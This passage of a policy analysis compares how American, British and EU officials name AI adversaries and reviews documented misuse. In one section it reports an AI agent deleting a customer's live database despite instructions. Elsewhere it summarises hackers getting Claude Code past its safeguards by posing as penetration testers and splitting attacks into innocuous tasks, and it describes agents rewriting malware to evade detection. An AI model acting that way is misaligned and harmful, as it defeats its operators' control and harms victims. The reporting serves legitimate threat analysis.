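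Terrorists do not appear in the comparison, but that does not show that the government had stopped worrying about them. The NCSC deals with computer intrusions, which terrorist groups have seldom been good at. Sunak's speech covered weapons, fraud and other dangers, while the NCSC assessments covered only intrusions, so part of the apparent change from terrorists to states comes from this difference in scope.

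NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, again separates highly capable states from other groups. The agency thought that in the near term only those states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations, because they had the money, data and experts. Most other groups would adapt commercial or open models. The agency expected such tools to reach a wider range of "state and non-state actors", including beginners who would buy them as a service.

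By then the NCSC's chiefs were naming countries regularly. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) reports that the agency's review that autumn identified China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as persistent and highly capable adversaries, alongside criminals. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told the CYBERUK conference that most of the nationally significant threats the agency handled came directly from states, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. In a 2026 lecture he traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Computer Weekly adds that he named Russia, China and Iran. Horne counted cyberattacks of every kind, so the figure does not show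 how many attackers used AI.

Horne made his plainest accusation on 3 November 2026, when he said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and was best positioned to do it (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). He also accused Russia of persistent attempts to break into military networks, and Iran of operations against people it saw as a threat. China's *Global Times* responded the same day with Guo and Li's *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (2026), in which a Chinese software executive said that Western countries were the ones turning AI into a weapon.

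The agency's most specific forecast that day was that a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware was "highly likely" to hit critical infrastructure by 2028, which on the British scale means an 80% to 90% probability. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand money, is mostly a criminal business. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) accordingly named both criminals and states in its first sentence, while other headlines focused on China.

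Horne's advice would also work against either adversary. He blamed organisations that had spent decades "doing tech on the cheap" and told them to repair their systems. He did not ask for a lead over China or for limits on what it could buy. The NCSC explained in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors wanted but would make them faster and more efficient. A hospital that installs its security updates is safer from both Chinese intelligence officers and blackmailers, so the agency could name the more alarming adversary without changing its advice. Martin noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but not yet a matching rise in attacks exploiting them.

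### Whether states replaced terrorists

British warnings still named terrorists. Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, wrote in his *IRTL Annual Report 2023*, published in 2025, that terrorists will exploit generative AI's ability to create text, images and sounds. He sorted the possible harms into seven categories. *UK Terrorism Review Warns of Generative AI Threats* (Werner, 2025) reports that he considered chatbots that radicalise users the most difficult of these problems.

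Hall's concern differs from Sunak's, and his warning about terrorists leads to domestic law instead of cooperation with rival states. A person who comes to believe in violence after months of conversation with a chatbot can attack with a knife or a car, so the supply chains that the 2023 assessors found reassuring offer no protection. Testing models for help with virology would not reveal this danger either. Hall, a lawyer, advises ministers on criminal law, and British courts can punish incitement to violence without any agreement with Beijing.

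The National Security Strategy of June 2025 discusses terrorism and organised crime but puts rival states first. In it, the government accused Russia, Iran and China of hostile activity in Britain and said the country had to prepare for a direct threat to its territory, possibly in wartime. It listed AI among the technologies in which Britain needed strengths of its own, which is closer to how American officials talk about a rival than anything in the Bletchley papers.

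The texts therefore support the view that warnings began to name hostile states alongside terrorists and criminals, and that ministers' speeches then gave states more prominence. Cybersecurity warnings had named states throughout. In biology and chemistry, the British government still rarely says who would use an AI model to make a weapon, but the institute's tests are most relevant to people without their own laboratory or experts. The AI safety texts changed most, because ministers kept them separate from ordinary security policy in 2023 but no longer did by 2025.

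### Why the British warnings changed

The summit explains much of the silence about states in 2023. Sunak wanted a statement that China would sign, and his officials wrote the agenda accordingly. The NCSC, which did not need China's signature, criticised China within weeks. But the summit does not fully explain the earlier texts. The government set up an institute to test American models for help with biological weapons and kept it after the summit, which it would have had little reason to do if it feared only Chinese hackers.

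Britain's limited ability to compete in an AI race is another part of the explanation. Sunak ranked the country third in technology behind the United States and China, and boasted of investing almost £1 billion in a supercomputer. Amodei later estimated that DeepSeek alone had about $1 billion worth of chips. A country in this position cannot expect to win a race, so it gains more from rules that bind the leaders. Britain also had something to offer under such rules, because the leading companies had given its testers privileged access to their models.

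This weakness did not change between 2023 and 2025, so it can't explain the new emphasis on states, but it may explain what Britain did next. Even when Kyle and Horne put states first, they recommended tests, secure systems and work with allies. Kyle wanted "the democratic world" to keep its lead, and most of the companies that held that lead were American.

The timing of the renaming suggests that British ministers also had Washington in mind. On 11 February 2025, at the Paris summit where Vance attacked excessive regulation, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that China and the EU signed. British officials complained that it said too little about global governance and national security. Three days later, Kyle renamed the institute and stressed that it would not study freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias, two subjects that irritated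 the Trump administration. Lutnick did not rename the American institute until June.

But alignment with Washington explains the tone better than the substance. Kyle told his audience that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and the British institute continued to study that risk. The NCSC was already naming hostile states before Trump's election. Britain also had its own reasons, including Russia's war in Ukraine, which had made ministers of both parties more worried about hostile states, and Labour's plan to use AI for economic growth. A minister who wants businesses to adopt AI may prefer to talk about security against hackers, which sounds like a service to them, than about safety, which can sound like a constraint.

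### The EU's AI Act

The EU's first warnings were similar to Britain's. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the same statement about extinction that Sunak would quote six weeks later, and proposed the same kind of expert panel. But the EU was also about to pass a law, which required a different kind of description of the risk.

The AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It treats the most capable general-purpose models as carrying "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is one of them. That threshold is a tenth of the general one in Biden's order. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, which goes further than Biden's order did. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

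Recitals introduce an EU law and explain its purpose but create no duties. Recital 110 describes the risks, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered" for developing, acquiring or using weapons. It also covers models that find and exploit software flaws, interfere with infrastructure, copy themselves or spread disinformation. The legislators did not specify whose barriers they meant. The wording suggests people who can't make such weapons now, a description that fits a poor country's government as well as a terrorist.

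Some of the recital's wording came from the UK Government's Bletchley declaration, which diplomats had worded so that China and the United States could both sign it. Both texts refer to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and the recital attributes the need to watch for these risks to "international approaches". EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, about five weeks after the Bletchley summit.

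The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these general terms into a procedure. It is voluntary, but a company that follows it can more easily show that it obeys the Act. The safety chapter requires companies to examine four dangers: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation of people. The CBRN entry covers models that lower barriers for "malicious actors" or increase the damage an attack could do. It therefore applies both to beginners who could not make a weapon without a model's help and to experts who could use that help to make a worse one.

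The code is more specific about thieves. Companies must state which attackers their security is meant to keep out, including outsiders who do not work for a state, disloyal insiders and any other attackers they expect. Hendrycks and colleagues set a similar limit on information security. A company with an especially capable model might have to count foreign intelligence services among the attackers it expects, but the code leaves that to the company's judgement.

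### Why product law names risks

The EU AI Act is mainly a product-safety law. Under European product law, a manufacturer has to consider how people could foreseeably misuse its product, estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, and change the product or warn buyers. A drill maker does not have to know whether a careless child or a burglar will use the drill. The regulator can order the company to alter the drill or withdraw it from sale, but has no such power over people who misuse it.

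AI developers follow much the same steps. They identify a danger, build scenarios of how it could come about, test the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and add safeguards if it is not. The attacker's skill matters in the scenarios, because beginners and professionals need different kinds of help. But naming an enemy would add little to companies' legal duties, since the law can regulate only the companies.

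The EU's legal powers also made the AI Act less likely to name a hostile state. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the legislators based the Act mostly on their power to regulate the single market. They excluded AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A law against a hostile state would have needed other powers. The Council, where national governments meet, does name adversaries under its foreign policy powers. In July 2023, with the required agreement of every member state, it imposed sanctions on Russian individuals and organisations for running fake news websites.

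Not naming an adversary has some advantages. The same duties apply to a model from California, Paris or Hangzhou if its developer offers it in the EU, and they also cover the most capable open-weight models. European officials don't have to decide whether a Chinese company is a threat before they ask for its test results. This resembles the shared safeguards that people worried about terrorists want from China, except that China has no say in the EU's rules.

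This approach also has disadvantages. A company cannot learn from a list of four dangers which attackers to focus on most, so it might test only for the lone novice with a virus. Hersman and Nelson complain that the field already does this. Fines may not deter a developer with no staff or assets in Europe, and the Commission cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### Police, diplomats and trade officials

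Officials elsewhere in the EU name adversaries freely, but differ on which ones. Europol, the police agency, published a report on ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. Europol was most concerned about fraud, disinformation and cybercrime, but also noted that someone with no prior knowledge could use a chatbot to learn about many kinds of crime, including terrorism. Its yearly reports on terrorism have since described extremists who use AI to make propaganda. These adversaries fit Europol's job, which is to help national police forces with serious crime and terrorism.

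Europol has also found it harder to leave states out of its warnings. In its March 2025 assessment of organised crime, it warned that AI was making criminal networks faster and harder to detect, and that some of them worked as proxies for "hybrid threat actors", meaning states and others that mix sabotage, cyberattacks and propaganda. Kreps had described this overlap between states and hackers.

Trade officials had a rival state in mind from the start. In June 2023 the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published an economic security strategy on fragile supply chains, attacks on infrastructure, economic coercion and the leakage of sensitive technology. Officials insisted that it was not aimed at any one country. In October the Commission listed AI among the four technologies it wanted to assess first, along with advanced chips, quantum technology and biotechnology. One criterion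 was the risk of civil and military fusion, nearly the phrase American officials had used to justify their chip controls on China. In a speech on China that March, von der Leyen had said more directly that European money and knowledge should not strengthen the armed forces of systemic rivals.

The strategy is the nearest European equivalent of the American chip controls, but Brussels could not simply copy them because member states decide on export licences. The most important European restriction came from the Dutch government, which from September 2023 required licences for more of the chipmaking machines that ASML sells abroad. The Dutch government also avoided naming China, although China was the obvious customer.

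The EU's diplomats name adversaries most openly. The European External Action Service, which runs the EU's foreign policy, publishes reports on manipulation by foreign governments. Its March 2025 edition examined 505 incidents from the previous year and concentrated on Russia and China. The service's analysts described AI as a cheap way to produce and spread false content. Identifying the adversary is their main purpose, because the Council cannot impose sanctions on a campaign's sponsor until they have exposed it.

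The Commission treated the same danger differently in its rules for companies. Before the 2024 European elections, it told large online platforms to assess how generative AI might mislead voters and to label deepfakes. Platforms have to do this whether a deepfake comes from the Russian government or a private citizen in the EU. The EU's diplomats name Russia because they can punish a government, while its market regulators focus on deepfakes because they can give orders to companies.

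In April 2025 the Commission addressed most of these adversaries in one internal security strategy, ProtectEU, which covers hostile states, organised criminals and terrorists. AI policy still has no one common adversary, because the strategy has little effect on what AI developers must test and the AI Act is largely irrelevant to Russian sabotage.

### Competitiveness since 2025

European leaders became much more worried about falling behind in AI after Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy, warned in a September 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was losing ground to the United States and China. At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large datacentres. She rejected the idea that Europe had already lost, saying global leadership was still open.

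This is the language of a race, but China's role in it differs from its role in Washington's version. Draghi warned about growth and productivity, and the competitor furthest ahead was the United States. Many European politicians also worry about depending on American chips and cloud computing. A policy to reduce dependence on both countries does not identify either as the adversary that will misuse AI, and it gives no particular reason to relax rules about biological weapons.

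Concerns about competitiveness have changed the EU's rules more than they have changed its warnings. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused and published the Code of Practice a week later. But in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that delays the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The delay does not apply to the duties on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

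The European case therefore weakens the link between racing to develop AI and fear of a hostile rival. European leaders decided to speed up mainly because they feared becoming poorer and more dependent, and they kept their rules on the most serious misuse. American officials and companies more often cited China as the reason to hurry.

### The three jurisdictions compared

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
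|---|---|---|---|
| Who might use AI to make weapons | Non-experts under Biden, "malicious actors" under Trump | Terrorists in 2023, mostly unnamed attackers since | "Malicious actors" |
| Who might use AI for cyberattacks or propaganda | Mostly China | Criminals in Sunak's speech; later China, Russia and Iran as well | Criminals for Europol, Russia and China for diplomats |
| Role given to China | Main rival | Partner in describing risks in 2023, named adversary in cybersecurity | Trading partner, competitor and rival at once |
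| Strongest measure | Export controls on chips | Government tests of models, with companies' cooperation | Binding duties on developers |
| Main change in 2025 | Safety order revoked, some chip sales to China allowed | State hackers moved to the front of ministers' warnings | More spending on AI and some rules delayed |

All three governments recognise both terrorists and rival states as adversaries, and they differ most in which one their strongest measures target. The United States wrote its strictest rules against China. The EU's strictest rules applied to developers and did not specify an attacker. Britain had no equally strong measure against either adversary and relied on its knowledge of the models and on its allies.

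The type of attack often predicts the named adversary better than the country issuing the warning does. Officials in Washington, London and Brussels usually describe the misuse of AI for biological weapons as something unskilled or unnamed people might do, and usually name governments when they discuss espionage or foreign interference. The clearest exception is the Bletchley summit, where participants discussed even cyberattacks as the work of non-state actors.

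## Who has in fact misused AI systems

Since 2024, AI companies have regularly published accounts of people they caught misusing their models. Most of these people were state hackers, propagandists or criminals. Terrorists rarely appear in these reports, and most of what outsiders know about lone attackers' use of AI comes from the police. There is no known case of a biological attack carried out with a model's help.

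### State hackers

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI described five hacking groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups used chatbots for routine tasks such as translating documents and fixing code, and Microsoft found no significant attack that relied on the chatbots.

The best-known case since then began in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a tool that can write and run programs, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

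The hackers chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Several copies of Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in.

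Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People still made the most important decisions, including whom to attack and what to steal. Only "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic's report made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. The report contained none of the internet addresses or file signatures that defenders use to look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, questioned how the hackers got so much useful work from models that often refuse other users' requests or give them misleading answers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that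 governments would regulate open models out of existence. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes that the company blamed a Chinese state group with "high confidence", but outsiders could not check that attribution either.

Later cases make Anthropic's account more plausible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and gives technical traces for several. One involves a Russian-speaking hacker whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole drone technology. When security software recognised the malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. The operation also involved tampering with hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices, a method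 that Microsoft had described separately in July 2026.

Google has found similar activity, so the evidence that state hackers use AI no longer comes from only one company. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. It also describes malware that targets Ukrainian organisations and contains harmless filler code, apparently written by a model to disguise the malware's purpose. In one program, the filler checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times.

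### Weapons, biology and propaganda

Anthropic's September report also describes six cases of work on conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In one, a Chinese defence researcher built software that ranks an opponent's radars and missile sites for attack, and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. This is close to what people who warn about rival states fear, though armed forces in many countries do similar planning and describe it as defensive. An operator linked to Iran used Claude to help design a surveillance system that combines licence-plate recognition with phone tracking, a clearer example of the repression that Amodei and Andreessen warn about.

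The five biological cases that Gounder described all involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In one case, researchers sought a grant to study, at a military institute, how the chikungunya virus could spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests. The researchers had reached Claude through an unauthorised platform, whose developer then routed sensitive questions to a more permissive model. In another case, a scientist planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.

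These cases give some support to Hersman and Nelson's complaint that AI companies neglect state programmes. Anthropic designed its biological filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and two projects on venoms and toxins went largely unblocked. But the cases do not show that scientists are more dangerous than loners. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity, but only activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", so it could not have found a loner this way. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

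States often use AI for propaganda, but much of it reaches few people. Microsoft counted more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July 2025, over twice as many as a year earlier. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to promote criticism of the United States. Google found no breakthrough in propaganda, and most of the propaganda that Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response. The main exceptions had state media backing. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian speaker used Claude to write pro-Russian stories for a radio station and contracts requiring its staff to be loyal to Russia.

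### Criminals

Anthropic's August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a hacker who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money. The Japan Times (2025) reports at least 17 victims in a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The hacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency and threatened to publish the data. Claude analyzed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Another criminal in the report used Claude to build ransomware for sale.

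Criminals had automated more of this work by 2026. Anthropic banned accounts that it thinks belonged to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to steal data from about 200 of the supplier's customers. The affiliate then copied login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

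In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had prepared to attack many victims through a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Google has "high confidence" that AI helped them find and exploit the flaw. The evidence is the style of the criminals' code, which has textbook formatting, long explanations and an invented severity score. Google warned the software's maker and may have prevented the attack.

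Fraud needs much less technical skill. A Chinese app studio used Claude to talk to at least 25,000 people through more than 4,700 fake dating profiles over two weeks in April 2026. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but there were about three AI profiles for every real person. Real workers handled the video calls so that customers would trust the rest of the service.

OpenAI judged in October 2025 that most bad actors were using AI to speed up old methods and gained no new offensive abilities, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Anthropic similarly said in 2026 that none of the cyberattacks it found depended on a wholly new technique. But it thinks AI has made attacks so much less work that one person can now do what used to take a team, which is a large change for victims.

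### Terrorists and lone attackers

Terrorists' best-documented use of AI is propaganda. By November 2023, Tech Against Terrorism had collected more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist channels. After the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, Islamic State supporters circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader. AI makes such material cheaper to produce, but these examples do not show whether it attracts more recruits.

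Two men who carried out bombings in the United States in 2025 had consulted chatbots beforehand. On 1 January a serving soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that he had set to explode outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. It blew up shortly afterwards, causing minor injuries to seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only publicly available information, along with warnings. On 17 May a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. A federal complaint against an alleged accomplice says the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives.

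Both cases involved ordinary explosives, the kind of threat that Brobst thinks AI companies neglect. The cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not that the chatbots made the attacks possible or more harmful, since both men might have found similar information with a search engine.

The Yemeni weapons case is harder to classify. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests but not all. A test of the rocket seems to have failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why. The Houthi movement controls most of northern Yemen. The United States lists it as a terrorist organisation, but it also has an army, collects taxes and governs millions of people. If the cell worked for the Houthis, people who warn about terrorists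 and people who warn about rival states could both cite the case.

The most capable lone attacker in Anthropic's report was a French-speaking political hacker who used Claude in spring 2026 to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacker gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a site where anyone could look up individuals linked to a political movement.

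Anthropic concludes from such cases that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. The French speaker's success suggests that the advantage the NCSC saw for highly capable states in 2025 is shrinking, at least against websites and political organisations. That success does not show that someone working alone could match the Russian operation against ministries and military suppliers.

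### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance said the hackers had spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and the company's internal AI tools (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026).

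The theft is weak evidence that AI models make hackers more capable. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and the other steps needed no AI. Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic thinks the hackers used ordinary automation with human oversight, not an AI agent, to launder the money through about 12,000 wallets in about 40,000 transactions. The theft shows more clearly that a company's own AI tools can give intruders a way in.

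North Korea also uses AI more directly in its thefts. Fortune (2025) reports that North Koreans used AI to get jobs at cryptocurrency companies by pretending to live elsewhere, then used their access to help steal funds. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that the North Korean government was responsible for almost 90% of losses from cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 (Greig).

In these thefts, a government acts like a criminal gang. Michael Barnhart, who studies North Korean hackers, says TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen money to Chinese criminal launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. But Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, says North Korea spends the proceeds on weapons of mass destruction.

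This combination makes the usual remedies less effective. Companies and investigators froze about $3 billion of the Binance money, but American police cannot arrest hackers in North Korea. Deterrence is also weaker because sanctions have already cut off most of North Korea's legal trade. Keeping advanced chips from the country would not have prevented the theft, since the hackers used Binance's own AI tools.

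### What the records leave out

An AI company can see only what people do on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use several models in one operation. The researcher who planned attacks on Taiwan also ran a model on a private network, and the Yemeni cell built simulation tools that work without Claude. If attackers moved from Claude to their own copies of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic would see less misuse even if the total had grown.

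Attribution is also uncertain. Hackers who steal a customer's access key can make their requests appear to come from that customer. Anthropic describes a group in the Chinese city of Changsha as conducting espionage, but two of its members were undergraduates, and one was applying for a hacking job at a security company. They might have been working for the government, for a contractor or for themselves. Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, were probably Chinese in origin. But in some fake-employment schemes that resembled North Korean ones, OpenAI could not determine the culprits' nationality.

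The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones, which are not typical of misuse. It bars users in China and Russia, so it may ban them for their location even when the harm is unclear, as it did with the toxin researchers. An American agency that used a model for espionage with the company's permission would not appear in a list of banned accounts. Anthropic also campaigns for chip controls on China, and its reports about Chinese hackers support that position. This is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, though it does not make the reports false.

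States and organised criminals are easier to detect than lone attackers because they use AI more. Suppose that each message about a planned attack has an independent 1% chance of alerting the company. A lone attacker who sends five messages has about a 5% chance of being detected, while a group that sends 500 has a 99% chance. The record would then contain many more groups than lone attackers even if equal numbers of each were planning attacks. In both American cases from 2025, the public learned that the attacker had used a chatbot only after the bombing.

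### Frequency and worst-case severity

Criminals seem to be the most frequent attackers. In its October 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft found that at least 52% of cyberattacks with a known motive aimed at extortion or ransom, while 4% were purely espionage. Microsoft counted attacks with or without AI, but AI has made extortion easier.

Counting attacks can mislead because a few cause most of the damage. If all 17 known victims in the August 2025 extortion case had paid the highest ransom, the total would have been $8.5 million. The Binance thieves took more than 700 times that amount in one theft.

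Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean operators appear repeatedly in AI companies' reports of misuse, so people who warn about rival states can cite many actual cases. Those who warn about terrorists have few recorded attacks to cite and rely mainly on how many people a biological attack could kill.

The absence of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe so far is weak evidence against the warnings. ChatGPT has been public for about four years. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% in each of those years, there would still have been a 66% chance of seeing none. At 1% a year, the chance would have been 96%. Four years without one are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower estimate, which should hardly change the mind of someone with good reasons for the higher one. Models have been able to give accurate laboratory guidance for less time than that, so the absence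 of a catastrophe in that period is even weaker evidence.

The strongest warnings about rival states, from Aschenbrenner and Amodei, are that a dictatorship could use AI to gain lasting dominance, which has never happened either. Frequent espionage shows that rival governments are hostile and want to use AI, and it is a good reason to protect companies and ministries from hackers, but it reveals little about whether a lead in AI would become permanent. Someone who dismisses bioterrorism because it has no precedent should be equally sceptical of AI-enabled world domination.

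Some serious incidents of 2026 fit neither kind of warning, because AI agents took harmful actions without a human attacker. In an earlier example, from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it to make no changes. Neither vetting users for terrorist links nor keeping chips from China would prevent such malfunctions.

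## How governments, publics and attackers respond to the adversary named

People who warn about terrorists expect rival governments to cooperate against them. The agreements on nuclear terrorism give this expectation some support, and the talks the United States and China have held on AI since 2024 are its most direct test so far. Voters may also back different policies depending on which adversary the warnings name, and would-be attackers may learn from the warnings of an opportunity they had overlooked.

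### China's own warnings about terrorists

On 18 October 2023, eight days before Sunak's speech, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that calls on governments to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and international criminal gangs. The initiative also objects to measures like the chip controls that American officials had tightened the day before. It opposes exclusive groups of countries and the use of technological monopolies or coercive measures to disrupt AI supply chains.

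In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework. Much like Biden's executive order, it warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A second version, a year later, added that extremists and terrorists might acquire knowledge of such weapons through poorly managed AI.

These statements committed China to very little, and the two governments still disagree about who is a terrorist. But the statements mean American officials did not have to persuade Beijing that the danger exists. If rivals need only a shared enemy to cooperate, the United States and China had one by late 2023.

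### From Geneva to Busan

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the meeting as the first official dialogue on AI between the two countries, and its results as modest. The American delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

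Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that the NSCAI had recommended in 2021. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The commitment addressed the danger from the two countries' own weapons, not from terrorists.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, mainly to settle a trade dispute. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) begins with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies. In the Chinese account, Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries might cooperate. But by May 2026 the two governments had not formally discussed the risks of AI for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*,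 an article in a newsletter on Chinese AI safety.

### The protocol that one side announced

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up an AI protocol. A particular aim was to keep the most powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, according to AFP's *Bessent to CNBC*. Lawder reported for Reuters that government officials were worried about criminals or terrorists using Mythos to disrupt the financial system. The administration had presented AI mostly as a race with China, but it was now making the argument for cooperation that people who fear terrorists had made for years.

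No other official document from the summit supports Bessent's account that the talks on AI would be about terrorists and criminals. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Iran, North Korea, new boards for trade and investment, and Chinese purchases of aircraft and farm goods, but not AI. China's Foreign Ministry announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesman mentions promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but not non-state actors.

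Beijing had a practical reason not to repeat Bessent's wording. Keeping models away from non-state actors would mean stopping several leading Chinese companies from publishing their weights, and such a rule would affect American companies much less. Bessent later told Curi and Caputo (*Scoop*, 2026) that he expected the talks to cover both open and closed models. The draft restrictions on exporting malware technology that China published that October show that it does worry about misuse, but it wrote those rules on its own.

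### From attackers to incidents

Bessent had said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to begin. On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Such incidents need not involve an attacker. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the planned hotline was meant to help the two sides agree on major risks such as AI agents that escape control.

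Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and had to keep the technology under human control. He did not say whose misuse he meant. A few hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail.

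Two days later, both governments confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the American announcement agree on both measures. The American announcement uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that neither government had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what information they would share.

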